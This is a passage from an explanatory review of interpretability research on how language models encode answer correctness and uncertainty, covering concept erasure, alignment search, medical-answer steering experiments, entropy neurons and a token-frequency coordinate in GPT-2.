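Cho and colleagues used linear adversarial concept erasure, which searches for the direction whose removal most damages any linear probe trained afterwards. Removing one direction lowered the AUROC from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51 in all five models they tested. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness.

However, this result can't show how many dimensions the signal occupies. Suppose the averages for right and wrong answers differ by 1 in each of eight coordinates. Removing the mean-difference direction, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), makes the averages equal in all eight. If the groups have the same Gaussian spread, every linear probe then scores at chance, as it would if the signal had occupied a single coordinate.

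A second method, iterative nullspace projection, gave a very different result. It trains a probe, removes the direction of its weights, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. After 32 rounds, probes still reached AUROCs of 0.58 in GPT-2 and 0.75 in Qwen2-7B.

The two methods can disagree even when there is only one signal. In the earlier example with a mean difference of (3, 1), removing that direction lowers the best AUROC from 0.84 to 0.5. Removing the direction of the best probe weights lowers it only to 0.73, because part of the mean difference remains. So the number of rounds needed is not a count of signals either.

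Failed detection also doesn't show that the model relied on the direction, because the AUROC measures the performance of a probe that the researchers trained. In the (s, s) example, erasing the second coordinate would ruin a probe that reads it but wouldn't change the model's output. Henry's removal of concept directions has the same limit, because it measured the remaining separation between groups and not the model's answers.

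In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed the more direct test of removing a property from the hidden states and measuring the model's behaviour afterwards. They tested properties such as part of speech in BERT, and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt word prediction. Patel and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they suppressed uncertainty features and measured the accuracy and entropy of the model's answers.

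### How many dimensions a swap needs

Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search to count the dimensions that affect a classifier's prediction. They trained a rotation matrix so that swapping k of the rotated dimensions between a right and a wrong answer would flip the prediction, for values of k from 1 to 32. In the five models, the AUROC was highest when k was between 1 and 5.

| Model | 1 dimension | Best score (dimensions) | 32 dimensions |
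|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

One dimension scores within about 0.01 of the best result in every model, so the exact number of dimensions at which each score peaks means little. The results are compatible with a single dimension.

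Cho and colleagues call this the number of causal dimensions. But they worked on stored hidden states without running the rest of the model, so the swaps could change only the classifier's prediction, not the model's answer. Their result is a limit on how many dimensions the classifier needs. Finding out how many the model uses would require making the swap during a run and checking whether the answer changes, for example from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

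### Medical mistakes that steering did not correct

A readable signal helped little in correcting medical answers. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer each multiple-choice exam question ten times, with written reasoning. Liu calls a wrong response "overthinking" if the model got the same question right at least six times out of ten. These failures seem good candidates for correction because the model can usually find the answer.

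A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong responses with 71.6 per cent accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the larger group. The abstract calls the 71.6 per cent figure balanced accuracy, but the paper's results section gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent. A probe separated overthinking from correct responses more accurately, at 81.5 per cent.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations, varying the direction, layers and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. The main version, which chose a vector to suit the type of failure, changed accuracy on 1,273 test questions by −0.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). A control experiment with the same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the null result.

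The pushes were strong enough to change the model's answers. In three configurations that Liu examined more closely, 38 to 56 per cent of the answers changed, often towards one favoured option letter. All the failure types shared a direction from wrong to right responses, and adding it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. A direction can therefore strongly affect the output without making it more accurate.

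Liu also erased the overthinking direction while the model was running, a test that Cho and colleagues did not do. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. This suggests that the model uses some information along the overthinking direction, though not necessarily information about overthinking. About 88 per cent of the direction overlaps with the general difference between right and wrong responses. Liu suggests that the direction also carries information the model needs to answer, and acknowledges that it might itself be part of correct reasoning.

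| | Cho and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short answers to misconception questions | Medical questions with written reasoning |
| Source of the direction | Right and wrong answers supplied by the researchers | The model's own right and wrong responses |
| Scoring | Word overlap with reference answers | Chosen option |
| Best result compared with no steering | Error rate about 4 points lower in Qwen2-7B | No reliable improvement |

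The last row narrows the gap between the studies, because the 9.1 points in Qwen2-7B are the difference between the results of pushing in opposite directions. An improvement of 4 points would still fall outside Liu's confidence interval for the main method.

Timing may explain part of the difference. A probe for overthinking was only 54 per cent accurate (chance was 50) at the end of the medical prompt, before the model had written anything. The signal develops as the model reasons, so a fixed vector computed from finished responses may not suit the earlier steps. Liu also trained a small neural network to adjust each hidden state individually. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.025). This is one positive result among many tests, but it suggests that using a fixed vector is part of the problem.

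Steering against mistakes can work on other tasks. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) found a direction for statements that a source text doesn't support. They report that changing it during generation raised or lowered the rate of such statements. Checking a summary against a text in the prompt may be easier than recalling and combining medical facts.

### Neurons that flatten the output

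Another approach starts with the model's components instead of a labelled dataset. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in the last layer's MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had found in GPT-2, add unusually long vectors that seem to barely change the scores of possible next tokens.

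They act through the normalisation just before the output. Suppose the final hidden state is (4, 3, 0), and the model rescales every vector to length 5. After rescaling, the first coordinate is the score for "Canberra", the second is the score for "Sydney", and the third affects neither score.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) |
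| Length | 5 | 13 |
| After rescaling to length 5 | (4, 3, 0) | (1.54, 1.15, 4.62) |
| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | 0.84 bits | 0.97 bits |

The neuron writes only to the third coordinate, but this makes the vector longer, so the model shrinks the other coordinates more when it rescales the vector. The two scores move closer together, and the model becomes less certain without changing its top answer.

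In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that converts the final hidden state into token scores maps about a dozen of the 768 directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activity at its average, once while letting the rescaling factor change and once while holding it constant. For 100 random neurons, this changed the model's prediction loss by about the same amount in both cases. For six entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the rescaling factor was held constant. The team also found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

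*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms this. Disabling the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation, disabling them changed neither entropy nor loss.

These neurons hedge the model's predictions by lowering its confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a passage of 100 tokens, GPT-2 Small became very confident about the second copy. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average cut the output's entropy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been limiting that confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but reduced the penalty for confident mistakes. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that the tests linking these neurons to copying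 covered only repeated text, not cases where a document contradicts what the model has learned.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change certainty more directly. They move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text, which a model defaults to when the context provides little information.

Both kinds of neuron regulate output uncertainty, but neither is evidence of a signal for correctness or for certainty expressed in words. A readout can also miss a direction that the model uses. For example, the output vectors of entropy neurons would seem barely to matter under the logit lens, because they change the probabilities through the rescaling.

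### When one coordinate has a meaning

Token frequencies also explain the unusual coordinate 275 in a GPT-2-scale model with 768 coordinates and 11 layers. This coordinate became an uncertainty signal early in training. If a final hidden state points entirely in this coordinate's negative direction, the model predicts roughly the overall frequency of each token. More negative values therefore shift the prediction towards common tokens and reduce the influence of the context.

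The vector that best reproduces the token frequencies has roughly half its weight in coordinate 275 and a quarter each in coordinates 360 and 573. Coordinate 360 favours tokens that start a document, and coordinate 573 favours tokens that continue a word.

The role of coordinate 275 traces back to the random starting values. The embedding of "the", which makes up about 3.4 per cent of the training text, happened to start at −3.7 in this coordinate. In the first training step, tokens that often follow "the" got negative output weights in this coordinate. Those tokens tend to be common, so in the next step the MLPs learned to push almost every hidden state in the negative direction. This strengthened the association between the coordinate and common tokens, and the process continued. The model also had no separate output offsets, which could have stored the token frequencies instead.

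This is compatible with the earlier point that individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little on their own. The rotation argument behind that point concerns a finished model, so it doesn't require training to spread every signal evenly over the coordinates. The starting values alone may not explain why the signal settled on an axis, because random Gaussian values favour no direction. However, common training methods such as Adam scale the update for each coordinate separately, which treats the axes differently from other directions.

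A coordinate is therefore worth interpreting when the model's weights give it a distinct role. For coordinate 275, the evidence is the output weights, which determine how the coordinate changes the prediction. This evidence is more direct than a probe's success, but only removing the coordinate during a run would show how much the model depends on it for ordinary text. The number 275 is arbitrary, since training from different starting values could put the same signal on another coordinate or spread it over many.
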